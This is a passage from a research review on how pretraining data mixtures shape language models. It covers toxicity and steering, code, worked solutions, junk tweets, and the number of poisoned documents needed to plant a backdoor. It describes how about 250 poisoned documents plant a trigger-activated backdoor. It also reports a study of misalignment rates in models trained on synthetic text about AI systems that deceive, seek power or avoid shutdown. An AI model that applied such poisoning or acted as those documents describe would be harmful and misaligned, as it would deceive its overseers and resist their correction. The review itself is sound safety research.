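The main result comes from steering, which changes a model's behavior as it generates text, without retraining it. Li's group used a method called inference-time intervention. They identified the 30 attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) whose activity best distinguished toxic from harmless text, then pushed that activity in the harmless direction at one of three strengths. At every strength, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan data in pretraining rose to 10%. It increased again at higher shares but stayed below that of the steered model trained without 4chan data.

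The table compares the clean model with the 10% model. Loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so the rise in loss shows how much steering worsens those predictions.

| Steering | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RealToxicityPrompts | Clean: loss | 10%: ToxiGen | 10%: RealToxicityPrompts | 10%: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
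| Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Comparing the two models at the same steering strength exaggerates the benefit, because medium and strong steering damaged the 10% model more. Strong steering cut the typical probability it gave to the correct next token from 7.3% to 4.0%. Comparing the models at a similar loss is fairer. On ToxiGen, the 10% model still has a large advantage, since weak steering makes it less toxic than strong steering makes the clean model, at a much lower loss. On RealToxicityPrompts, the advantage is small. The 10% model scored 20.1 at a loss of 2.65 and 14.3 at 2.85, while the clean model scored 20.4 at 2.72 and 13.3 at 2.88.

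The group also tried ordinary supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. Toxicity scores afterwards were as follows:

| Dose of 4chan | Supervised: ToxiGen | Supervised: RealToxicityPrompts | DPO: ToxiGen | DPO: RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 28.0 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 26.2 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
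| 10% | 37.6 | 25.8 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 25.8 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 26.4 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

The DPO results are the most convincing evidence for the claim. Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts more than halved between doses of 0 and 10%, while the loss barely changed (2.71 and 2.73). With supervised fine-tuning, toxicity varied by only about two points across all doses. The best dose, and how much it matters, therefore depends on the removal method. It is about 10% for steering, 10 to 15% for DPO, and 0% without detoxification.

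### Why a rare concept is hard to edit

The proposed explanation assumes that a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of its internal activity. A space with M dimensions has room for only M directions at right angles to one another, so if a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, some of their directions must overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

Li and colleagues measure the overlap for each concept, or feature, separately. If vᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1, its entanglement is

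Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

The product vᵢ · vⱼ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. An entanglement of 0 means the feature is at right angles to all others, and 1 means it lies on the same line as another feature. The definition uses the absolute value because opposite directions interfere as much as identical ones.

Entanglement matters for editing because a push along one direction also moves the activity along every direction that overlaps with it. Suppose that steering subtracts s units along the toxicity direction v. The model's reading of another feature j then changes by

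−s (v · vⱼ)

If the directions for toxicity and another feature have a cosine of 0.8, removing 5 units of toxicity also removes 4 units of the other feature, compared with 1.5 units at a cosine of 0.3. If the model needs that feature for ordinary writing, strong steering will damage the writing.

Rare concepts should overlap more with others because training reduces the average error over all the text. A concept that hardly ever appears contributes little to that average, so storing it in almost the same direction as a common concept raises the error only slightly. With more examples of the rare concept, confusing the two raises the error more, and training then moves their directions apart.

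The group tested this on a toy transformer (the type of network behind language models) with 4 dimensions. Three random generators produced cyclic sequences over the same four symbols, which gave the model 12 features to represent. They then varied how much data one generator contributed and trained ten copies of the model on each mixture. When that generator's data were scarce, its features were more entangled than the others. As its share grew, the entanglement of its features fell sharply toward the average for the other features, about 0.8.

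A known result called the Welch bound limits how well N directions can be spread over M dimensions. The largest entanglement among them is at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M)) = √((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)) = √(8 / 44) ≈ 0.43

The toy models were therefore far from the theoretical limit. The bound applies to the most entangled feature, and a single feature can be below it if the others are closer together. Giving toxicity a less entangled direction could make other concepts harder to edit, but the group didn't measure this side effect in the language models.

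### Evidence from inside the language models

Li and colleagues couldn't calculate entanglement for Olmo-1B because nobody can list all the features of a real language model, so they used probes instead. A probe is a simple linear classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether the input is toxic. They trained one for every attention head on 8,960 texts from ToxiGen, holding back a fifth of them for testing.

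Average accuracy was 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points higher in the 25% model than in the clean one (95% confidence interval). The gain is small, but the 25% model also had more heads with very high accuracy, and steering uses only the best heads. Of the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction, about 11 were toxic in the 25% model and 6 in the clean one.

These findings fit the explanation but don't confirm it, because a probe can become more accurate when the toxicity signal is stronger, even if that signal overlaps with other features as much as before. The loss figures fit the explanation poorly. A less entangled direction should allow steering with less damage, but steering did more damage to the 10% model at medium and strong settings. However, the same setting may push the two models by different distances, which would make that comparison unreliable.

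Better representation also can't by itself explain why steered toxicity rose beyond a dose of 10%, since toxicity recognition kept improving up to the highest dose. Toxicity may stop getting easier to remove at some point while the amount to remove keeps growing. Steered toxicity would then fall and later rise as the dose increases, and the dose at which it is lowest would depend on the strength of the removal method.

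### How far the 4chan result can be trusted

The sweep covers one model size and two seeds per dose, which is enough to take the large DPO effect seriously but not to tell whether 10% or 15% is better when the scores differ by half a point. Total tokens grew with the dose, and the check that held them equal covered only MMLU. It seems unlikely that 11% more training alone would halve toxicity after DPO, but a model trained on additional C4 instead of 4chan would have tested this directly.

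The classifier is a bigger concern, because Welbl's human raters often disagreed with its high toxicity scores after strong detoxification, and Li's group had no human raters. Heavily steered models with a much higher loss may also receive low toxicity scores partly because their text is less coherent. 4chan also differs from C4 in subject, style and grammar as well as toxicity, so increasing the share of toxic text also increased the share of forum posts.

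Li and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically generated prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts against the clean model and on 38.5% against the 10% model. This 7.5-point difference could be due to chance, since its margin of error is about 10 points.

Other researchers have continued to reduce toxicity in the training data or during training. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, had a language model rewrite toxic passages while preserving their meaning. When they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the rewritten text, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 42% to 18%. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) identifies harmful tokens and suppresses their influence during training. This cut toxicity by up to ten times compared with ordinary training and up to three times compared with standard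 detoxification methods such as DPO. Both results are consistent with the 4chan sweep, in which raw toxicity also fell with less toxic text, but they show that keeping toxic text and removing its effects later is only one way to get a low toxicity score.

### Text about AI misbehavior

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on text about misbehaving AI systems makes models misbehave. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then trained them on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining. One model's data contained almost no discussion of AI, and another's contained the natural amount. For other models, they added synthetic documents in which AI systems deceive people, seek power or avoid being shut down. These documents made up about 1% of tokens.

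The test offered each model a choice between an acceptable and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. The group measured the rate of misaligned choices before and after post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and then DPO:

| Pretraining text | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 31% |
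| Natural amount | 45% | 35% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Misaligned AI added in midtraining only | 67% | 45% |
| Misaligned AI added at the very end | 74% | 46% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 13% |

The third row shows the same pattern as the 4chan sweep. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the pretrained model worse, but after post-training it was better than the model trained on the natural amount of such documents. Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation, that early exposure makes the behavior easier for post-training to target.

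But the effect reversed when the documents were added late. The two late additions used about 500 million synthetic tokens, less than a tenth of the amount in the third row, and still produced much higher rates before and after post-training. Bad text can therefore help or hurt depending on when the model is trained on it. The higher rates stayed roughly the same after another 728 million tokens of harmless fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions and Python code.

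The evidence for the benefit is thin, however. Each model took about 20,000 GPU hours to train, so the group trained only one seed per mixture, and their error bars reflect differences in prompt wording but not random variation between training runs. The effect before post-training was also narrow. On a separate set of questions with no matching synthetic documents, the misalignment rate was 40% with or without the added text. Something other than post-training can also lower the rate. In the model trained on documents about misaligned AI throughout, it dropped early in midtraining, although the share of such documents stayed the same, and the group has no explanation for the drop.

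*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal et al., 2026) compared models for which measures such as rephrasing harmful content began after 0, 20 or 60% of the tokens. With earlier starts, probes separated safe from harmful text more cleanly, and starting at 0% made the models easier to steer toward safe output. Under ordinary text generation, though, models whose interventions started at 20 to 60% were often the most robust, especially after later fine-tuning on harmless data. As in the 4chan sweep, the models with the clearest internal representations of harm weren't always the safest.

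### Hazardous knowledge

Filtering seems to work much better when the target is factual knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) removed biology documents that could help someone build a weapon, and added other text to keep the total at 550 billion tokens. They compared a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered data with models trained at two levels of filtering. Both levels removed about 8.4% of documents from the main training stage. In the final 50 billion tokens, the strong filter removed 9.4% and the weak one 5.0%.

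The filtered models scored at about chance on hazardous questions when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. Their general abilities showed no loss. They also resisted attempts to reverse the effect by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the relevant science for up to 10,000 steps, and did so far better than models whose safeguards came from post-training. However, they could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering doesn't protect a model that can search the web.

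Removing bad text works well here, even though adding it helps with toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because the 4chan result applies to propensities, such as insulting people or complying with harmful requests, and not to precise knowledge. A model can put together an insult from ordinary language, so filtering leaves it able to be toxic but with a poorer representation of toxicity. A laboratory method appears in only a few documents, and a model that has never read them can't easily reconstruct it.

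This distinction is still a hypothesis, but it has some support beyond the 4chan sweep. O'Brien's group also tested models that Maini and colleagues had pretrained on data filtered for generally harmful content. Those models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and prompts containing several examples of bad behavior could still make them misbehave. The results on AI misbehavior also support the hypothesis weakly. After post-training, the model trained on almost no text about AI chose misaligned actions slightly more often than the one trained throughout on text about misaligned AI.

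## Code, reasoning text and junk text change abilities they do not target

Filtering toxic text lowered some models' question-answering scores. This is a side effect, meaning a change in an ability that the varied data did not target. Researchers who vary the share of code are mainly interested in side effects, because many developers believe that code improves a model's general reasoning as well as its programming. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) note in *To Code, or Not to Code?* that Meta raised the share of code in its pretraining data from 4.5% for Llama 2 to 17% for Llama 3. Sweeps partly support the developers' belief. Code improves some abilities and weakens others, and the best dose depends on the ability.

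### Code helps with formulas and arithmetic but hurts language tasks

Petty and colleagues suspected that code teaches a model to combine familiar parts in new ways, because the same variable and function names recur in many combinations. They tested this with COGS-vf, a task in which the model translates an English sentence into a logical formula. For example, "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes a formula with "eat" as the action and the hedgehog as the one who does it. They fine-tuned each pretrained model on such pairs, then tested it on sentences with an unfamiliar structure. Phrases such as "on the mat" described only the object of a sentence in the training data, but could describe the subject in the test.

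They summarized each dose curve by the slope of a fitted straight line. On these structural tests, the slope was 0.147 in the replacement design and 0.165 in the additive design. A slope of 0.147 means that the fitted accuracy rises by 14.7 percentage points between 0 and 100% code. At 50% code, the additive line gives an accuracy of 24%, compared with 15% for models trained on the same total amount of plain text, so longer training can't explain the gain.

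Code is full of matched brackets, so the models might only have learned to write tidier formulas. To test this, Petty's group counted how often the brackets balanced. Code made little difference in most conditions, and in the replacement design the brackets balanced slightly less often on the structural tests. The group concludes that the models became better at working out who did what to whom. However, the check is crude, because a formula with balanced brackets can still be malformed.

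Slopes for other tasks show how much the effect varies:

| Task | Replacement | Additive |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence to formula, new structures | +0.147 | +0.165 |
| Arithmetic, one digit | +0.062 | +0.172 |
| Arithmetic, five digits | +0.121 | +0.397 |
| Turning active sentences into passive ones | −0.416 | −0.263 |
| Finding the element that several words share | −0.093 | −0.049 |
| General knowledge | −0.084 | −0.097 |
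| Reasoning about fantasy scenarios | −0.047 | −0.062 |
| Interpreting indirect answers | −0.013 | +0.006 |

In the replacement design, arithmetic performance peaks at 40 to 50% code and then declines, so a straight line fits it poorly. The additive series ended too early to show any such decline. Its arithmetic slopes also lack a plain-text baseline, so some of the gain may reflect longer training.

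The largest loss was on turning active sentences into passive ones, a task with ordinary English as both input and output. Longer training explains part of the additive loss, because accuracy also fell when the group trained models for longer on plain text. Code lowered accuracy further, and at the 50% point the fitted lines give 64% with code and 82% with the same total amount of text.

General knowledge declined about as much in the additive design as in the replacement design, so a shortage of ordinary text can't fully explain the decline. Petty and colleagues suggest that the share of language matters as well as the amount. Limited capacity is another possible cause, since a model with 374 million parameters has to use the same weights for code and facts.

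The lines are rough summaries. The R² values in the group's tables probably give the share of the variation that each line leaves unexplained, rather than the usual explained share, because they are close to 1 for the flattest lines and lower for steep ones. If so, the amount of code explains 59% of the variation behind the 0.147 slope and only about a quarter of the variation in general knowledge.

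Most of these tasks come from BigBench, a collection of 204 tests, and with that many tests some slopes will look steep by chance. Petty's group therefore ran a permutation test. They shuffled the code shares within each task and refitted the lines to get slopes that chance alone could produce, then compared the spread, average and quartiles of the real slopes with those of the shuffled ones. To judge the differences, they pooled the two sets of slopes and randomly divided them again 10,000 times.

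For multiple-choice tasks in the replacement design, the real slopes varied more than the shuffled ones (p = 0.0002, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance). The cutoff for the top quarter of slopes was also higher (p = 0.006), but the average was not significantly different. Code therefore made the models better at some tasks and worse at others, with no reliable effect on average. Petty and colleagues conclude that code helps on balance, but the test of the average does not support this.

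### Reasoning, knowledge and programming have different best doses

Aryabumi's group ran a similar replacement sweep and plotted reasoning, world knowledge and programming separately. They trained six 470-million-parameter models on 200 billion tokens each, with code making up 0, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% of the data. They measured reasoning as the average score on everyday language tasks, such as completing a sentence or working out what a pronoun refers to. They tested world knowledge with factual questions, and programming by having the models write short Python functions.

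Reasoning was best at 25% code, where the score was 3.4% higher than the text-only model's in relative terms, equivalent to a rise from 50 to 51.7 points. It held up until 75% code and then dropped quickly, ending 18.3% below the text-only model at 100%. World knowledge fell as the share of code rose, by 3.4% at 25% code, 31% at 75% and 86% at 100%. Programming was best at 100% code.

Judging by the reported scores, the programming curve flattens as the share of code rises, although Aryabumi and colleagues describe it as linear. The model trained without code scored zero, and the all-code model scored 2.6 times as high as the 25% model. If the curve were linear, it would have scored four times as high. The first quarter of the code therefore produced almost 40% of the programming ability, with a small loss of knowledge.

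In both sweeps, factual knowledge declines as code replaces text, and some other abilities peak at an intermediate dose. Arithmetic peaks at 40 to 50% code and everyday reasoning at 25%. This difference is most likely due to the tests, because arithmetic resembles code more than completing a story does. But the true peak for reasoning could also be at 10% or 40%, because Aryabumi's group trained no models between 0 and 25% or between 25 and 50%.

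At 50% code, Aryabumi and colleagues' models had also trained on more text, 100 billion tokens compared with 66 billion in Petty's replacement series. The extra text could delay the damage from replacing text with code. It included books, Wikipedia and scientific papers, while Petty's text came only from web pages. Aryabumi and colleagues also trained one model per dose, compared with Petty's five, and a 3.4% gain is small enough that chance could account for some of it.

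The sweep covered only one model size. At 2.8 billion parameters, the group compared training recipes instead of code shares. Models that began with a lot of code and continued mostly on text did better on language tasks, but worse at programming, than a model trained on half code throughout. The same was true at 470 million parameters. This is some evidence that the trade-off persists in larger models, but it doesn't show whether the best share of code is still 25%.

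The order of the training data also matters. One 470-million-parameter model trained first on half code and half text, then on text with 10% code, so about 30% of its tokens were code overall. Its world knowledge was 4.1% better than that of a text-only model with the same training budget, whereas mixing in 25% code throughout had made knowledge slightly worse. The group also gave a trained model 40 billion more tokens of high-quality data. When 20% of the data in this final stage was code, reasoning improved by 3.6% and world knowledge by 10.1%. Without code, reasoning didn't improve and world knowledge rose by 3.1%.

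The kind of code also matters. When Aryabumi's group replaced a tenth of a code-only model's training data with synthetic, formally verified programming problems, reasoning improved by 9% and programming by 45%, although the code share stayed at 100%.

### Physical and social reasoning move apart

An average over many reasoning tests can hide opposite movements within it. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, looked at individual tests. They pretrained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures, combining three sources of web text with three compositions:

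| Composition | Code | Web text | Curated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-heavy | 25% | 65% | 10% |
| Balanced | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Code-heavy | 45% | 25% | 30% |

For each test, the paper reports the correlation between the code share and accuracy, which is −1 if accuracy falls in perfect step with the code share and +1 if it rises in perfect step. In the larger models, accuracy on physical reasoning tended to fall as the code share rose. The correlation was −0.77 on PIQA, which asks how to use everyday objects, and −0.80 or −0.94 (the paper gives both figures) on HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday scene continues. Accuracy on social and more abstract questions tended to rise with the code share, with correlations of +0.51 on SIQA, which is about people's feelings and motives, +0.35 on the yes/no questions of BoolQ and +0.24 on CommonsenseQA.

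The losses are better established than the gains. With nine mixtures, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 in absolute value to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none of the three positive correlations does.

Fan and colleagues suggest that code harms physical reasoning because it seldom describes the physical world. However, as code grew from 25 to 45% of the training data, web text shrank from 65 to 25%. The loss of web text, the likely source of descriptions of people cooking or repairing things, could account for the whole decline in physical reasoning. The growth in curated text, such as Wikipedia and scientific papers, could also explain some of the gains.

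Code's negative effect on commonsense performance mostly persisted after instruction fine-tuning, so developers can't count on fine-tuning to undo it. In the 240-million-parameter models, the correlation between the share of code in the pretraining data and average performance on all the commonsense tests was −0.86 after pretraining and −0.78 after fine-tuning.

Other results changed with model size. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation with code went from +0.12 in the small models to −0.68 in the large ones. The effect of web text reversed more clearly. Compared with lightly filtered web pages, pages chosen for educational value raised average accuracy on this type of test by 5.0 points in the small models and lowered it by 4.4 points in the large ones. The exact figures are unreliable because one of the four tests in that average has only 56 questions.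 Still, the reversal suggests that a sweep on a small model may not be a safe basis for choosing a large model's mixture. The sweeps by Petty's and Aryabumi's groups both used models with under half a billion parameters.

### The best code share inferred from existing models

Repeating a sweep at every model size would take a lot of compute. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) instead compared 92 existing open models with between 11 million and 110 billion parameters. They trained a program based on decision trees to predict each model's benchmark scores from its design and training data, then calculated how much each feature, such as the share of code, moved the predictions. Code shares above about 20 to 25% raised the predicted programming score and lowered the predicted scores on several language tests. They conclude that 15 to 25% code gives a good balance.

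This range agrees with the 25% peak for reasoning in Aryabumi's sweep, but it is weaker evidence because nobody varied code alone. Developers who use more code may also filter their text differently, have trained their models more recently or choose different sources for the rest of their data. Meta, for instance, changed much besides the share of code between Llama 2 and Llama 3. The prediction program can adjust only for the differences that Liu's group recorded. Many developers don't publish their data mixtures, so the group relied partly on estimates from text that the models generated without a prompt. Liu and colleagues say that their analysis is observational and that causal claims need experiments.

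The program's errors are also large compared with the effects in question. When it used data and design features as well as model size and training tokens, its average error fell from 8.1 to 6.9 percentage points on a programming test and from 4.4 to 3.7 on a test of science questions.

To check the result, the group pretrained models with 460 million parameters on different shares of code, for 10 billion tokens each. The results largely matched the predictions, with the best share near 8% for language tasks alone and 15 to 25% for a balance of language and programming. The sweep was small, and the runs covered only the first tenth of the planned training schedule.

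A balanced optimum also depends on how much someone values each ability. Suppose that x percent code adds 0.4x points to a programming score and takes 0.01x² points from a language score. If programming has weight w and language has weight 1 − w, the net benefit is

0.4wx − 0.01(1 − w)x²

which is largest at

x = 20w / (1 − w)

For the same data, the best share of code is 20% if programming and language count equally, 40% if programming counts twice as much as language, and 10% if it counts half as much. Any single recommended share therefore depends on a judgment about how much each ability matters.

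### A small share of worked solutions is enough

Code is one way to expose a model to step-by-step procedures. Another is to include worked solutions to mathematics problems, which developers used to save for fine-tuning but now often add to pretraining. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, varied their share from 0 to 100% in a replacement design. The rest of the data was general mathematical text from the web. Each model had 150 million parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens. The group then measured the loss on solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems:

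| Share of worked solutions | Loss | Passes over the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.785 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.613 | 3.6 |
| 20% | 1.608 | 7.2 |
| 30% | 1.674 | 11 |
| 50% | 1.768 | 18 |
| 80% | 2.148 | 29 |
| 100% | 7.513 | 36 |

The loss was lowest when worked solutions made up 20% of the training data, but a 10% share produced 97% of the improvement. The model typically assigned the correct next token a probability of 16.8% without worked solutions and 20.0% with the 20% share. At 50%, most of the benefit was gone, and at 100% the probability was about 0.05%.

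Much of the decline probably comes from repetition, as in the sweep by Sedova and colleagues. The solutions totaled only 277 million tokens, and the model trained only on solutions reached a training loss of 0.2 while its loss on GSM8K kept rising, a clear sign of memorization. With several billion tokens of distinct solutions, the best share might be well above 20%.

Loss is also an indirect measure of problem-solving ability, because a model can predict the wording of a solution without being able to solve the problem. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the format, since the training solutions resemble the test solutions more than web text does.

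Huang and colleagues also worked out why the best share should vary. In their theoretical setting, a model learns single facts, each of which says that a certain relation leads from one entity to another. It also learns chains that combine L such facts. Every fact appears on its own in training, but a fraction q of them never appears in a chain. The test measures whether the model can use those held-out facts in chains anyway. For a simplified transformer with many entities, the best weight on single facts is approximately

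β = 1 / (2 − z + √(z² − z + 1)), where z = L(1 − q)

With chains of two steps and 30% of facts held out, z is 1.4 and β is 0.54. Lengthening the chains to four steps raises β to 0.60, while holding out 70% of the facts instead of 30% lowers it again, to 0.52. The weight always stays between one third and two thirds, so the model needs both kinds of data.

Longer chains call for more single facts. Huang's group's intuition is that a long chain takes up more of a fixed budget, which makes it more important to cover the facts elsewhere. Experiments with a small ordinary transformer mostly followed the formula, as did an English-language task about relationships between people, where the best share of single facts was higher for four-step questions than for two- or three-step ones. In the mathematics sweep, the best mixture also shifted with the difficulty and the number of distinct solutions,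 so the 20% optimum is specific to one collection of solutions and one test.

For timing, the group kept worked solutions at 20% of all tokens but used only web text for the first part of a 10,000-step run. The solutions then had to fit into the remaining steps:

| Steps before the solutions start | Share afterwards | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.744 |
| 2,000 | 25% | 1.754 |
| 4,000 | 33% | 1.771 |
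| 6,000 | 50% | 1.853 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 2.411 |

Adding solutions from the start gave the lowest loss, and Huang and colleagues recommend it. But a delay of 4,000 steps raised the loss very little, and the large losses came when solutions made up half or more of the later data. The series can't separate the effect of starting late from that of concentrating the solutions at the end, where they displace almost everything else. It also doesn't contradict the benefit of code in the final stage of Aryabumi's training, because that stage contained only 20% code.

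### Short, popular tweets weaken reasoning and long-context skills

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, varied text that they expected to do harm, whereas developers add code and worked solutions because they expect them to help. The researchers drew on a million posts from Twitter (now X) and defined junk in two ways. By the engagement definition, junk posts have fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total, while control posts have over 100 tokens and none of these responses. For the quality definition, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini sorted posts into high-quality text and junk, which had superficial topics or an attention-seeking style. It agreed with human raters 76% of the time.

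The group took models that had already finished their training, trained them further on about 1.2 million tokens of posts, and then fine-tuned them on 5,000 general instructions. They compared pure junk with pure control posts in four models, but varied the junk share only in Llama 3 8B. The table gives its scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions that the model answered after reasoning step by step, and on RULER, which tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long text:

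| Junk share | ARC, engagement | RULER, engagement | ARC, quality | RULER, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |
| No posts | 77.2 | 93.9 | 77.2 | 93.9 |

Under the engagement definition, scores on ARC-Challenge and RULER both fell as the junk share rose, though the first 20% had almost no effect. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 questions, so the difference between two scores has a margin of error of up to about 4 points, and the decline is clear only from 80% junk upward. The decline on RULER was clear at 50%. The score on RULER's variable-tracking part fell much further, from 86.3 to 22.4.

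The curve was different when junk was defined by quality. Scores barely changed as the share of junk rose to 80%, then dropped at 100%, so replacing a fifth of the junk with better posts was enough to prevent the drop.

Other behaviors didn't change as gradually. With engagement-based junk, the risk score on AdvBench, a test with harmful instructions, was 68 to 69 at doses of 0 and 20%, then 89 to 91 at every higher dose. A questionnaire score for psychopathic tendencies fell from 39.7 with no junk to 29.4 at 50% junk, then rose sharply to 74.1 at 80%. The untouched model scored 2.2, so training on the control posts alone changed the score far more than raising the junk share from 0 to 50% did.

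Because the engagement definition combines length and popularity, Xing and colleagues tested each separately. Choosing posts only by length reduced the ARC score by 10.0 points and the RULER score by 16.9, relative to the matching control. Choosing only by popularity reduced them by 16.6 and 13.7. Short posts are therefore not the whole cause, and popularity seems to matter more for reasoning. The group also analyzed the posts and concluded that neither a less varied vocabulary nor short text alone can explain the decline. But popular posts may differ from ignored ones in subject, tone and many other ways, and the experiments don't identify which property causes the decline.

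The mistakes suggest that the models partly learned to answer briefly. In the model trained on engagement-based junk, 84% of the wrong ARC answers came without any reasoning. When the models had to answer these questions directly, junk lowered scores by only 4.6 points instead of 14.9. The loss of step-by-step reasoning accounts for much of the decline, though apparently not all of it.

More training reversed only part of the decline. After fine-tuning on up to 50,000 instructions or further training on up to 2.4 million tokens of web text, the best ARC score was 17.3 points below the original model's. About 5 of those points are not due to junk, because the model trained only on control posts also scored about 5 points below the original.

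The graded effect is good evidence that the choice of posts caused the decline in Llama 3 8B. The training recipe and approximate number of tokens were the same at every dose, and a single unlucky run at 100% couldn't have produced the lower scores at 50 and 80%. But the slope only compares junk with the posts it replaced. The engagement controls were among the longest 1% of posts, so some of the difference on RULER may arise because long text helps, not because short text harms. The curve also doesn't show that a small share of tweets harms a model during ordinary pretraining. The researchers trained a finished model on nothing but tweets for a short time, and even then, replacing 20% of the control posts with junk made no detectable difference to reasoning or long-context scores.

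## Backdoor examples and whether their number or their share matters

A few hundred documents can teach a language model a backdoor even when they make up less than a thousandth of a percent of its training data. A backdoor is a hidden behavior set off by a cue in the input, called the trigger. Researchers study backdoors mainly because an attacker could plant them through the training data (data poisoning). Backdoors are also convenient for measuring how models learn from rare examples. The behavior almost never occurs without the targeted examples, so the baseline is close to zero. Researchers can also give one model the same prompts with and without the trigger, using the prompts without it as a control.

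### Stating the dose as a percentage

Researchers have usually stated the dose as the percentage of training data that an attacker controls. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes studies using a form with a field for the amount of poisoned data, "reported as percentage". The benchmark *PoisonForge* (2026) sets the dose at 1% in nearly all its experiments.

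Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, showed why a percentage is not enough. They worked with image classifiers and four published methods of altering training images. Two of the methods create backdoors, and the other two make the classifier mislabel one chosen image. The group kept the dose at 1% while the training set grew from 500 to 50,000 images. These are some of the success rates, in percent:

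| Training images | Altered images | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 46 | 100 | 6 | 26 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 63 | 88 | 10 | 50 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 76 | 76 | 4 | 56 |
| 50,000 | 500 | 78 | 26 | 92 | 53 |

Neither the share nor the count predicts the result for all four methods. Each column would be constant if only the share mattered, and success would rise or level off down every column if only the count mattered, but for the convex polytope method it fell by three quarters. Each method had its own training setup in this comparison. When the group tested all four in a common setup, success never exceeded 33% and showed no steady trend with dataset size. They concluded that equal percentages are not comparable between datasets of different sizes.

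### 250 documents at every model size

The distinction between count and share matters most in pretraining because the datasets are so large. Earlier pretraining work had assumed a share of 0.1%. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, kept the number of poisoned documents fixed as the dataset grew, so the poisoned share fell. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset, with 6 to 260 billion tokens. They trained each combination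 with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three seeds for each count, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. The group measured this by perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is, expressed as an equivalent number of equally likely choices per token. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success, because the text was then noticeably degraded. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

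The shares follow from the average document length:

250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens

420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016% (13 billion parameters)

420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035% (600 million parameters)

The second figure is for the smallest model's standard training set. The same documents made up 0.007% of that model's half-size set of 6 billion tokens.

The experiment tested only three counts, so it can place the threshold only between 100 and 250 documents. The number needed could therefore differ between model sizes by a factor of up to 2.5 without the experiment detecting it. A threshold set by the documents' share of the training data would differ much more. If the smallest model needs 100 to 250 documents in 12 billion tokens, the largest would need about 2,200 to 5,400 in 260 billion, but it needed no more than 250.

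A second possibility is that clean data do dilute the effect, but larger models learn from fewer examples and the two changes cancel out. However, the backdoor was also about as strong in the runs with half and double the data, which vary the clean data fourfold without changing model size. Progress during training also suggests that clean data do little to dilute the effect. At any given fraction of a run, every model had seen the same number of targeted documents but a different amount of clean text, and the backdoors emerged at similar points, especially with 500 documents.

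### Density, update steps and forgetting

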